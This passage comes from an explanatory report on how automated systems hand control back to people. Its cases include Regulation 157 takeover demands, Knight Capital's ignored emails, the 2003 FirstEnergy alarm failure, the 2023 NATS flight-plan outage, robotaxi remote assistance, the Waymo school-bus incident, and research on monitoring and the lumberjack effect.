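6. The system then switches off. The car may not move again without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine.

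The driver has to take control of the steering to end the demand, and acknowledging the message isn't enough. The driver can still take control after the manoeuvre has begun. The regulation also requires the system to check beforehand that the driver is able to respond. At least two signs, such as blinking and head movements, must each have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If they haven't, the car warns the driver, and it issues a transition demand if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

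At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres during the ten-second wait after a takeover request. Braking to a standstill at 4 metres per second squared then takes another nine seconds and about 160 metres. Unless the car slows down during the wait, it therefore needs more than half a kilometre to stop after the request. This procedure is far too slow when a collision is imminent, so the system then brakes or swerves by itself and may delay handing over control until the danger has passed.

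The transition demand is a required intervention, because automated driving can't continue without the driver's response. But safety depends less on that response than it would if the car only issued a request, because the car stops even if the driver has fainted. The remaining risk is to the people in the stationary car, which may be in a live motorway lane, and to the traffic behind them. Evidence about takeover times is needed to judge whether ten seconds is long enough for a healthy driver to respond.

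Newer rules cover vehicles that have no person to take over. The UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* distinguishes systems that need a "fallback user" from those that don't. If a fallback user is absent or fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state. A system designed without a fallback user has no reply to wait for, so it does this as its first response instead of after a timeout. Human monitoring continues through manufacturers, which must continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, as UN News (2026) reports.

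### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, made trades in 45 minutes that eventually cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

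In the last days of July, Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, which splits customers' orders and sends the parts to exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still held Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A change in 2005 had also disabled Power Peg's check for whether it had bought or sold enough shares. When flagged orders reached the missed server, it sent out trades without stopping, and the router turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades.

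From about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent 97 emails to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. The emails referred to the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

The emails named the fault, and someone who understood them would have had almost an hour and a half to find it. But Knight had not assigned anyone to read them or specified a response, so in practice they were only log entries and would not have qualified as alarms under ISA-18.2. The SEC concluded that a procedure for including the messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses.

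Better alerts might not have been enough once trading began. When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, didn't display the limit, and gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy. It also wasn't linked to the router, so exceeding the limit didn't stop trading. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

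The losses averaged about $10 million a minute. If they had built up at a steady rate, Knight would have lost about $50 million before even a flawless human response five minutes after the opening. An automatic stop at the position limit, with a person required to authorise the restart, would have been much better suited to losses that fast. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

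Knight also had a warning the previous October. After a weekend recovery test, one trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system, but the SEC found that the firm still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. The benefits office has no way to test for this either.

### When the alarm itself fails

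At Knight, messages arrived but nobody used them. At FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, the control room's alarm software failed shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003, and nobody knew that the messages had stopped. The North American blackout began on FirstEnergy's power lines that day. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* lists the software failure as one of several causes, along with overgrown trees that touched the lines.

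The program stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the server running it failed. The software, including the stalled program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. This was a common-cause failure, since the stalled program probably brought down both servers.

Each server failure automatically paged the IT staff, who set to work without telling the control room. At 15:08 they restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed every process running, although the alarm program was still frozen. The staff didn't check with the operators that alarms were coming through again. An operator didn't tell them that the alarms weren't working until 15:42, after three major power lines had failed.

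The pages notified the IT staff, who responded. They could restart a server but did not run the grid, and the operators who ran it received nothing. ISA-18.2's requirement that an alarm reach the operator would have mattered a great deal here.

Other evidence was available to operators that afternoon. FirstEnergy's system was still collecting valid measurements, which they could have checked by hand if they had known they needed to. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility called about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Some paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading. The lack of alarms left people without information and also led them to discount good information from elsewhere.

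NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, holds the operators partly responsible for not recognising that their alarm system had failed when no new alarm had arrived for more than 90 minutes. That is fair only if so long a silence was unusual. If alarms arrive independently at an average rate of r an hour, the chance that a working system produces none in t hours is e^(−rt). At six alarms an hour, 90 minutes without one would happen about once in 8,000 such periods, and an operator should suspect the alarm system. At two an hour, it would happen about once in 20, which is easy to dismiss.

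The benefits office would be in a much worse position. If its date check finds a stale file once a year on average, there is about a 92% chance that a given month will pass without an alarm. Silence is weaker evidence of a fault when alarms are rare, so staff could never tell from silence alone whether the files were good or the check had stopped running.

The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a regular message confirming that the alarm is working. Each morning the check could report that it had run and that the newest pay date was two days old. A separate program would have to raise an alarm if the report didn't arrive, because a frozen alarm program can't report that it has frozen. FirstEnergy had no such arrangement. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* points out that an alarm system can be set up to signal its own failure, and also faults the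 company for lacking procedures to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools worked.

When a flight crew deliberately silences a faulty alert, an FAA rule requires the aircraft to indicate clearly that the alert is suppressed, so that nobody later mistakes the silence for normal operation.

### The stale file under four designs

Suppose the benefits office has now added a date check. At 6 a.m. it finds that the newest pay date in the file is a month old. The office could connect that finding to its 6,000 decisions in four ways.

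| Design | What the software does at six | What happens at two if nobody responds | Who bears the harm of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Records the result and carries on | All the decisions take effect | Claimants with wrong refusals or overpayments, and the public budget |
| Alert | Texts the engineer who looks after the feed and carries on | All the decisions take effect | The same people |
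| Veto window | Tells the duty manager that payments will go out at two unless someone stops them | All the decisions take effect | The same people |
| Hold until approved | Stops the run and asks the duty manager to release it | No decision takes effect | Everyone waiting for a payment |

If nobody responds, the log entry, the alert and the veto window all lead to the same 480 or so wrong decisions, including the refusal for the woman who lost her job and the overpayment to the man who started work. The three designs differ in how likely somebody is to respond and in what the response can achieve. Hardly anyone will read the log by two o'clock. The engineer will probably read the text alert but may have no authority over payments. The veto window gives the manager a deadline and a way to stop the run.

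An alert at six would give the engineer a veto window if they could also stop the two o'clock payments. The two designs differ in whether the recipient has the power to act before the deadline, and the wording of the message matters little.

Under the hold, the duty manager's absence harms different people. The man isn't overpaid and the woman isn't wrongly refused, but she receives no money. About 5,500 other claimants, whose cases the software would have decided correctly, also have to wait.

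Which is worse depends on how long nobody responds. If a wrong decision costs £1,000, as in the earlier example, letting the run go ahead costs £480,000. Suppose that each day's delay costs £50 a claim and that the usual 60 errors remain once the right file arrives. A one-day hold then costs £360,000, which is less than the faulty run, but a two-day hold costs £660,000, which is more. The break-even point is about a day and ten hours. These totals don't show how the losses are distributed, which also differs because the hold spreads a small loss over thousands of people while the faulty run concentrates large losses on a few hundred.

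A hold therefore needs its own deadline. The office could follow the structure of Regulation 157 by asking the duty manager at six, escalating to a second manager at eight, and releasing the claims that don't depend on income at noon. For the remaining claims, the office has no safe fallback comparable to stopping a car on the hard shoulder, so someone would have to decide in advance what those claimants receive if neither manager answers.

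### Being told without being able to act

Manheim and Homewood argue that writers on AI wrongly equate oversight with control. They use "control" to mean operational measures for preventing failures, which people set up beforehand or apply while a system runs. They use "oversight" to mean either governance or review after the event, which mostly serves to detect failures, repair the damage and give people reasons to do better. They conclude that oversight can prevent a failure only through some control. In their example, an anomaly detector that alerts a person prevents harm only if that person can then intervene.

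On this account, the engineer who gets the text at six but has no power over the payments can't exercise preventative oversight that morning. The engineer can still exercise remedial oversight, for instance by listing the claims the stale file affected so that caseworkers can correct them, or by having the check changed so that it stops the next run. A wrong refusal does much less harm if somebody corrects it the following day than if nobody finds it.

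Gaube and colleagues count both monitoring and intervention as oversight, so they would instead say that the engineer monitors and somebody else must intervene. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, and neither account supports a claim that the engineer's presence protected the claimants due to be paid at two.

If an engineer is notified of a problem and files a ticket that no one with authority reads, nothing changes that day or later, and it is difficult to say what the engineer oversees. The engineer may be a useful witness in a later inquiry, but notifying people provides oversight only when what they learn can reach someone who can correct a decision, change the system or hold somebody responsible.

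Organisations have some freedom in how they describe such roles. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with an inspector who rejects faulty goods. Managers can treat the inspector as part of the production system, which makes the inspection a control, or as outside it, which makes the same work oversight. Manheim and Homewood regard this as a real management decision because it affects how the company documents and runs the line. But a firm can also choose whichever description makes it look better. A regulator or an auditor can test that description by asking what the person could have stopped, and by what time.

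## Who is responsible for what during a fallback

At the benefits office, the engineer was responsible for repairing the feed and the duty manager for stopping the payments, while caseworkers would have been responsible for deciding individual claims by hand. Fallbacks usually divide the work this way, so an organisation has to settle beforehand who does each part and what each person needs to do it.

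### Five roles

A fallback involves five jobs. The watcher notices that something is wrong and raises the alarm. The case decider deals with the claims, flights or payments that the software can no longer handle. The repairer fixes the system. The authoriser decides whether the service may keep running in its degraded state, and within what limits. The incident lead is accountable for the whole incident, including anything the other four jobs don't cover.

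| Role | Information | Authority | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watcher | Live measurements, and proof that the alarms work | To declare a fault and call people in | Telling a fault from ordinary variation | Monitoring screens, an up-to-date contact list |
| Case decider | Facts about the case from a source the fault hasn't affected | To approve, refuse or postpone the case | Doing the task by hand, with recent practice | A working way to enter the decision |
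| Repairer | Error logs, design documents, recent changes | To restart or alter the live system | Knowledge of the system and of what it connects to | Logins, and the building if remote repair fails |
| Authoriser | Remaining capacity, how long it will last, who is harmed by stopping or continuing | To limit, continue or stop the service | Weighing risks across the whole service | A line to everyone who depends on it |
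| Incident lead | What the others know and what they are waiting for | To overrule, escalate early and spend money | Running an incident, which needn't include fixing it | All the others at once |

Someone who lacks an item in their row can't do the job properly, even if the organisation has clearly assigned it to them. The EU's AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but even a qualified engineer can't repair a system if their login fails on a public holiday.

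One person can hold several of these roles, and in a small office may have to, but some combinations are risky. A repairer who also authorises continued operation will be tempted to keep allowing ten more minutes to try another fix.

### The UK flight-plan failure of 28 August 2023

NATS, the company that controls en-route air traffic over the UK, lost its automatic processing of flight plans on a public holiday that was also one of the year's busiest days for air travel. An independent panel later reconstructed the day in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

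The trouble began with a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans across Europe, added extra waypoints, the named points that mark out a route, and passed the plan to NATS. The NATS software had to extract the UK part of the route. It found the entry point and then searched for the exit. It correctly rejected two candidates because the airline's original plan didn't contain them. The next was Deauville in France, coded DVL. The original plan did contain a DVL, but it was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software placed the exit from UK airspace far earlier in the route than the entry.

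The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep corrupt data away from air traffic controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which protected them against hardware faults, but they ran the same software. It had processed more than 15 million plans without encountering this combination of circumstances.

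Staff then entered data by hand, which cut capacity from about 800 plans an hour, typical of a busy period, to about 60. The control centre at Swanwick had only seven terminals for this, because staff normally used them just to correct the few plans that the software rejected. A second centre, at Prestwick, also had terminals ("access" in the table), but nobody there was trained to enter full plans ("skill").

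Flights already in the air took priority. The controllers' system held processed data for the next four hours, but those data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height or route, so the people at the terminals mostly entered updates to current flights. This protected safety, and the panel found no reported safety incident that resulted directly from the failure. NATS held back flights still on the ground by limiting traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 soon after noon, and 30 from 13:00.

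### Four levels of engineer

NATS organises its repairers into four levels, each of which knows more about fewer systems.

| Level | Who | Expertise | Involvement that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers on site at all hours | 50 to 60 critical systems, in outline | Tried a restart at 08:59, 27 minutes after the failure |
| 2 | System experts, on call at home on public holidays | About five systems | By phone from 09:06, on site at 11:47 |
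| 3 | Design experts, on no call-out roster | Detailed design of a system | First contacted at 11:53 |
| 4 | The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft | The software and its link to the message system | First call at 12:39 |

The on-call engineer first tried to fix the problem remotely, but a full restart required someone on site. At 10:12 the engineer and the duty manager agreed that the engineer should come in, and the journey took about an hour and a half. Staff also couldn't readily verify the engineer's login details. Later restarts also failed, for a reason nobody at NATS yet understood. The system that forwards messages to the flight-plan software kept the bad plan at the front of its queue until the software confirmed it had processed the plan. Each time engineers restored the connection, the system resent the plan and the software shut down again.

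To escape the loop, someone had to move one message into a different queue. The manufacturer's engineers understood how the two systems worked together better than NATS's experts, who knew them separately. The design expert didn't recognise the fault message and needed the manufacturer to interpret it. NATS also doesn't allow Level 3 engineers to change a live system, so even with a diagnosis, the person with the most knowledge would have needed a colleague from Level 1 or 2 to make the repair.

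The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, joined its first call seven minutes after the four hours of stored data had run out. Nineteen minutes later it told NATS how to isolate the plan. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. If the call had taken place at 10:12, when remote repair had failed, and the later steps had taken just as long, processing would have resumed at about noon, half an hour before the data ran out. That estimate is probably optimistic, because an earlier call would have started with less information, and Frequentis Comsoft said that NATS's earlier work had helped it rule out several causes quickly. Still, the margin is large enough to suggest that the order of the calls mattered more than how fast anyone worked.

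Staff contacted the Level 3 engineer late partly because they followed the escalation procedure. They were discussing whether they needed the engineer at 10:58 but didn't make contact until 55 minutes later. Senior people knew about the incident early, since staff had contacted the chief executive by 09:50. But NATS managed incidents through joint decisions, and no single post-holder was accountable for the incident as a whole. No one person had both the job of checking the repair's progress against the 12:32 deadline and the power to skip an escalation level if the repair was too slow to meet it.

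NATS handled the authoriser's job better. At 10:00 the senior engineer on duty, an operations supervisor and the manager of airspace capacity met and decided which restrictions they would impose if the repair failed, so they had in effect chosen their timeout action an hour before they needed it. But the people who depended on that decision heard about it late. NATS first contacted Eurocontrol about restrictions at 10:43, some regional airports learned of the failure from BBC News, and most airlines and airports couldn't question NATS directly until a conference call more than three hours after the failure. Airlines told the panel that an early warning would have helped even if the problem had then gone away. NATS worried that such warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented, but the panel recommended that it consider giving them earlier.

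### The price of more people

The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel estimated the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. NATS estimated the cost of two ways to have more people ready.

NATS would need about 200 more data-entry staff, working round the clock in the seven busiest months, to provide 80% of the software's capacity by hand. That would cost £10.75 million a year. If those staff could prevent the whole loss from such a failure, they would pay for themselves provided one happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS had also had a major outage in December 2014, though manual data entry might not have helped then. Cost alone therefore doesn't clearly rule out the idea. NATS also objected that manual entry on this scale would produce more errors and an unacceptable safety risk. The panel accepted that a full or substantial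 manual backup wasn't justified on cost or safety grounds, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

Keeping a Level 2 engineer on site at both centres at all times would take another 102 engineers and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. NATS doubted that the extra engineers would stay expert, because its current Level 2 engineers learn from project work that the extra staff wouldn't do. The panel thought year-round cover might not be worth the money but saw a case for it in summer. On 28 August, having an engineer on site would have saved the travel time, but the engineer who travelled in tried restarts and they failed. Most of the benefit would have come from learning sooner that restarts didn't work and calling the manufacturer, and NATS could have called the manufacturer earlier without hiring anyone.

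A different software design could also have reduced the number of people needed. In June 2024, NATS discovered that the original 2018 version of the software had a separate check that would have detected the nonsensical result, sent that one plan to a person and carried on with the rest. The manufacturer left the check out when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS hadn't known it existed. With the check in place, one member of staff might have dealt with the bad plan in about seven minutes. NATS had earlier defended the shutdown by arguing that the software couldn't determine whether one plan was faulty or many. The panel wasn't persuaded, and the 2018 check supports its view that the software should have been designed to set the plan aside.

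### Who can take over a vehicle

Rules for automated driving divide up the same jobs under other names. J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 3 car drives itself but relies on a "fallback-ready user", a qualified person who must be able to take over on request. This person needn't watch the road but must be receptive, which means they will notice a request or an obvious mechanical failure, such as broken suspension, for which the car may not issue a request. The fallback-ready user is therefore mainly a case decider and occasionally a watcher. At Level 4, the system must handle failures and stop safely by itself, within the areas or conditions it was designed for.

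The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns legal responsibility for self-driving vehicles. A "user-in-charge" is a person in a position to control the vehicle while an authorised self-driving feature is controlling it. While that feature is on, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives, but keeps a driver's other duties, such as having insurance. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. When a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting problems and leading the response to them. The Act leaves the operator to find staff for both roles.

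| Role | Has to watch? | Can drive the vehicle? | If they don't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback-ready user | No, but must notice requests and obvious failures | Yes | Some Level 3 systems can stop by themselves, but the standard doesn't require it in every case |
| User-in-charge | No, but must be able to receive a request | Yes | The vehicle must deal with the situation safely |
| Licensed operator | Must detect problems during the journey | Not necessarily | The vehicle still has to drive safely and legally |
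| Remote assistant | Usually only answers requests | Usually not | The vehicle is supposed to stop or pull over |

Remote assistants give information or advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. Much of the public information about them in the United States comes from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on seven companies' answers to questions he sent in February 2026.

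Six of the seven companies said that their staff don't drive vehicles remotely. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that staff advise Aurora's driverless trucks on matters such as unusual road closures, and that a truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Tesla, the exception, said in its letter that staff may take direct control as a last resort to move a stranded car, at no more than 10 miles an hour. Waymo's letter describes a tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the hard shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but staff had so far used the tool only in training.

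"Advice" covers jobs with quite different amounts of power. Some Waymo staff check whether a car is clean, and others suggest a path around an obstacle. May Mobility says its staff may approve a manoeuvre that takes the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. If the vehicle wouldn't make that manoeuvre without approval, the person is in the loop, in Baum and Laux's sense, and acts as an authoriser. A remote assistant in Michigan did part of an incident lead's work after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that the assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

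Waymo's staff also don't watch its cars continuously. The software triggers requests for help, so a car may never send one if its software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision. Zoox told the senator that its staff do monitor its fleet but give guidance only when a vehicle requests it.

### Delay and missing figures

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey was concerned about signal delays between vehicles and their remote assistants. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo reported median delays of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half its assistants work. May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. The senator's staff cited research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous, but they acknowledged that nobody has set a comparable limit for remote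 assistance.

When a vehicle asks for advice, network delay is usually the smaller part of the wait. At 35 miles an hour, a car covers about four metres in 250 milliseconds. Waymo says that a complete exchange, including the assistant's thinking, takes "a matter of seconds", and in five seconds the same car covers almost 80 metres. A vehicle that needs an answer to avoid a collision will get it too late from any of these centres. The companies accept this and leave collision avoidance to the vehicle. If nobody answers or the connection fails, their vehicles are supposed to reach a safe state on their own, typically by pulling over. The vehicle must still find somewhere to stop, and staff must be free to help it move again, which became a problem during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

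All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo argued that the number of requests isn't material because its vehicles resolve most of them before anyone answers. May Mobility said that the companies' figures aren't comparable and could mislead. Both objections have some merit, but the senator also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. That figure would exclude the requests Waymo considers irrelevant, yet Waymo withheld it too, calling it a trade secret. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. Because Motional didn't disclose the total number of interactions, these percentages show that the mix of problems changed, but not whether people intervene less often.

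### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car moved off.

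The companies had all assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances. It does, but more for some kinds of advice than others. A vehicle can check a suggested path against its own sensors and reject it if it would hit a cyclist. An answer to a factual question is harder to check, since the vehicle may have sent the question because its sensors didn't settle the matter.

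How much the answer should count depends on what the software already believed. Suppose it was 90% sure that the signals were active, and that assistants get such questions wrong 2% of the time, whichever answer is correct. After a "no", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

At a 16% probability that the school bus is loading, driving on makes sense only if passing a loading bus is less than about five times as bad as waiting for no reason, which hardly anyone would accept. A vehicle that could really reject advice would have stayed where it was or asked a second person. If the software had instead put the probability at 50% before the assistant answered, the same "no" would have lowered it to 2%, and the assistant would in effect have made the decision. Waymo did not explain in its letter how its software weighs an answer against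 its own reading of the scene, so either case is possible.

The senator's staff also asked whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence might have caused the mistake. Neither seems likely, because the assistant was in Michigan, where Waymo's median delay is shorter, and the licensing policy they criticise applies to Waymo's overseas workers. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its preliminary report in March 2026.

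### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, argues that people like that assistant, who work with automated systems, can absorb blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish argues that automation spreads control across designers, managers, software and operators, but ideas about responsibility have changed more slowly. People still look for an individual whose action came shortly before the harm. The operator is visible, acted last and often has formal responsibility, so the operator gets the blame, even with little control over what happened. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, in which a control-room light led operators to believe that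 an open valve had closed, and Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft.

Elish's argument depends on what counts as little control. The Air France pilots had full manual control, and different inputs could have saved the aircraft. But Elish argues that automation had left them with little practice for the situation they faced when it suddenly returned control to them. One can accept this and still hold that they made serious errors. Her cases show that misplaced blame happens and how, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common it is.

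The panel's findings on the flight-plan failure go against her prediction. The on-call engineer took an hour and a half to arrive while hundreds of thousands of people waited, and would have been easy to blame. The panel instead criticised the roster, the escalation procedure, the missing incident manager and the software, and it praised NATS staff for keeping traffic safe. The SEC likewise brought its case against Knight Capital, not the technician who missed a server. Both inquiries had time and access to internal records, which may be necessary to trace responsibility to the people who designed the arrangement.

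The Austin case seems to fit better at first. Two days after the NTSB released its preliminary account, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) attributed the incident to human error, though the investigators had not determined this. The assistant did make a mistake, and the car would presumably have stayed where it was after a "yes". But the assistant hadn't written the question, chosen the images or decided that a single "no" was enough to send the car past a bus.

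Other evidence points to the software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, Waymo attributes a series of earlier school-bus incidents to a software release. The cars stopped, calculated that they were obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of its way. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and updated 3,067 vehicles by 17 November 2025. Its account of the cause doesn't mention remote assistants. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents that the regulator has since recorded happened after the update. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête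 sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Because the inquiry concerns the company's remedy, official scrutiny has not so far centred on the remote assistant.

Waymo would also find it hard to blame the assistant without contradicting itself. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) emphasises that the driving system can use or reject an assistant's suggestions. If so, the system decided to act on the wrong answer, and Waymo is responsible for the system. If the system couldn't realistically have rejected the answer, the assistant had more than an advisory role, and Waymo is responsible for how it designed that role.

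An inquiry can use the table of roles to apply Elish's argument without excusing everyone who works beside a machine. It can ask whether the person had the information, authority, skill and access to do better and, if any were missing, who withheld them. A Level 1 engineer at NATS had no reason to know how the message queue worked, so it was reasonable to try restarting the software. An assistant who answered carelessly despite a clear picture of flashing lights would deserve some criticism, but one who saw a blurred image with the stop arms hidden would deserve much less.

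The UK's Automated Vehicles Act provides some of this protection by shielding the user-in-charge from prosecution for the vehicle's driving. When the vehicle asks the person to take over, it must allow a transition period, but the immunity ends with that period whether or not the person has taken the wheel. Legal responsibility can therefore pass to someone who looked up from a film only seconds earlier. Whether that is fair depends on how quickly people can regain control of a moving car.

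## How well people monitor automation and take over from it

People usually have to take over from a machine in difficult conditions, because the machine can handle the easy ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation also leaves them badly prepared to do so. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, which leaves the operator to watch the machine and deal with the abnormal conditions it can't handle. The operator no longer does the ordinary work that used to build the necessary skill.

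Operators who only monitor an automated process get out of practice at controlling it. An experienced operator moves an industrial process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An expert who has only watched for a few years may overshoot like a beginner, and then can't tell whether the resulting swings come from a fault in the process or from their own corrections. Operators also lose track of what the process is doing. People who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone called in during an emergency doesn't have that time.

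Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails, as it did at FirstEnergy. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

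Her paper is an argument based on experience in process plants and cockpits, not an experiment. She suspected that early automated plants ran safely partly because their staff had once operated them by hand, which later staff would not have done. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Organisations that automate to save on staff are unlikely to budget for this training.

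### Four steps and a deadline

A person taking over has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and do it. The takeover succeeds only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time available

The time available to intervene starts when the trouble begins, not when the alarm sounds, and ends when the harm can no longer be prevented.

In the earlier cases, people failed at different steps. FirstEnergy's operators were slow to notice that their alarms had stopped, so a warning that the alarms had failed would have helped them. Knight Capital's senior staff noticed the unwanted position early but didn't understand its cause, so an extra alarm would have helped them much less once trading had begun.

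Bainbridge bases her design advice on how much time the operator has to respond. If a process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is acceptable. For somewhat faster failures, operators can decide more quickly if they have practised their responses until they are automatic. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she requires a reliable automatic response from the system, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the process.

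### The lumberjack effect

Bainbridge's argument implies that the more a machine does, the longer people will take to understand a failure. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this by having people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. When it failed, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide. How much control people had kept over the task strongly affected their awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness most likely fell because people went from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers. They favoured an intermediate level of automation.

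Linda Onnasch and colleagues conducted a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments to look for the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves routine performance but makes performance worse when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The team ranked these from least to most automated, ranked the results in the same way, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order).

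The table shows their averages alongside results from a later study of nuclear power plant crews, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019).

| As automation increases | 18 experiments (average rank correlation) | Nuclear crews |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Improves (+0.51, from 16 experiments) | Not measured |
| Performance after a failure | Gets worse (−0.34, from 9) | No effect found |
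| Workload people report | Falls slightly (−0.24, from 12) | No effect found |
| Awareness of the situation | Gets worse (−0.29, from 11) | Improves |

The rankings show how consistently performance fell after failures, but not how far it fell. They can't show whether a person with a highly automated aid needed an extra second or an extra minute, and the time condition depends on that difference.

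The meta-analysis found no safe middle level of automation. Harm seemed greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action, with a correlation of −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues therefore recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a takeover might matter. The advice is sensible, but the evidence is thin. Only two of the six experiments that covered this change measured performance after a failure. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis.

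Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that the experiments provided little evidence about skilled work. Only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no difference.

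The two researchers then tested the prediction in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Eight licensed crews followed emergency and test procedures with software that gave them one of four levels of help, the lowest being none. During each scenario, a pressure relief valve failed to close. More automation didn't make the crews worse at dealing with the valve, and their measured awareness rose.

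Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with five objections. The study had no measure of routine performance, so it couldn't test for a trade-off. It had only eight crews. The awareness questionnaire asked how important various readings were, which an expert might know without knowing whether a valve was open. The crews reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, but this got little weight in the study. Finally, the valve had failed, not the software helping the crews.

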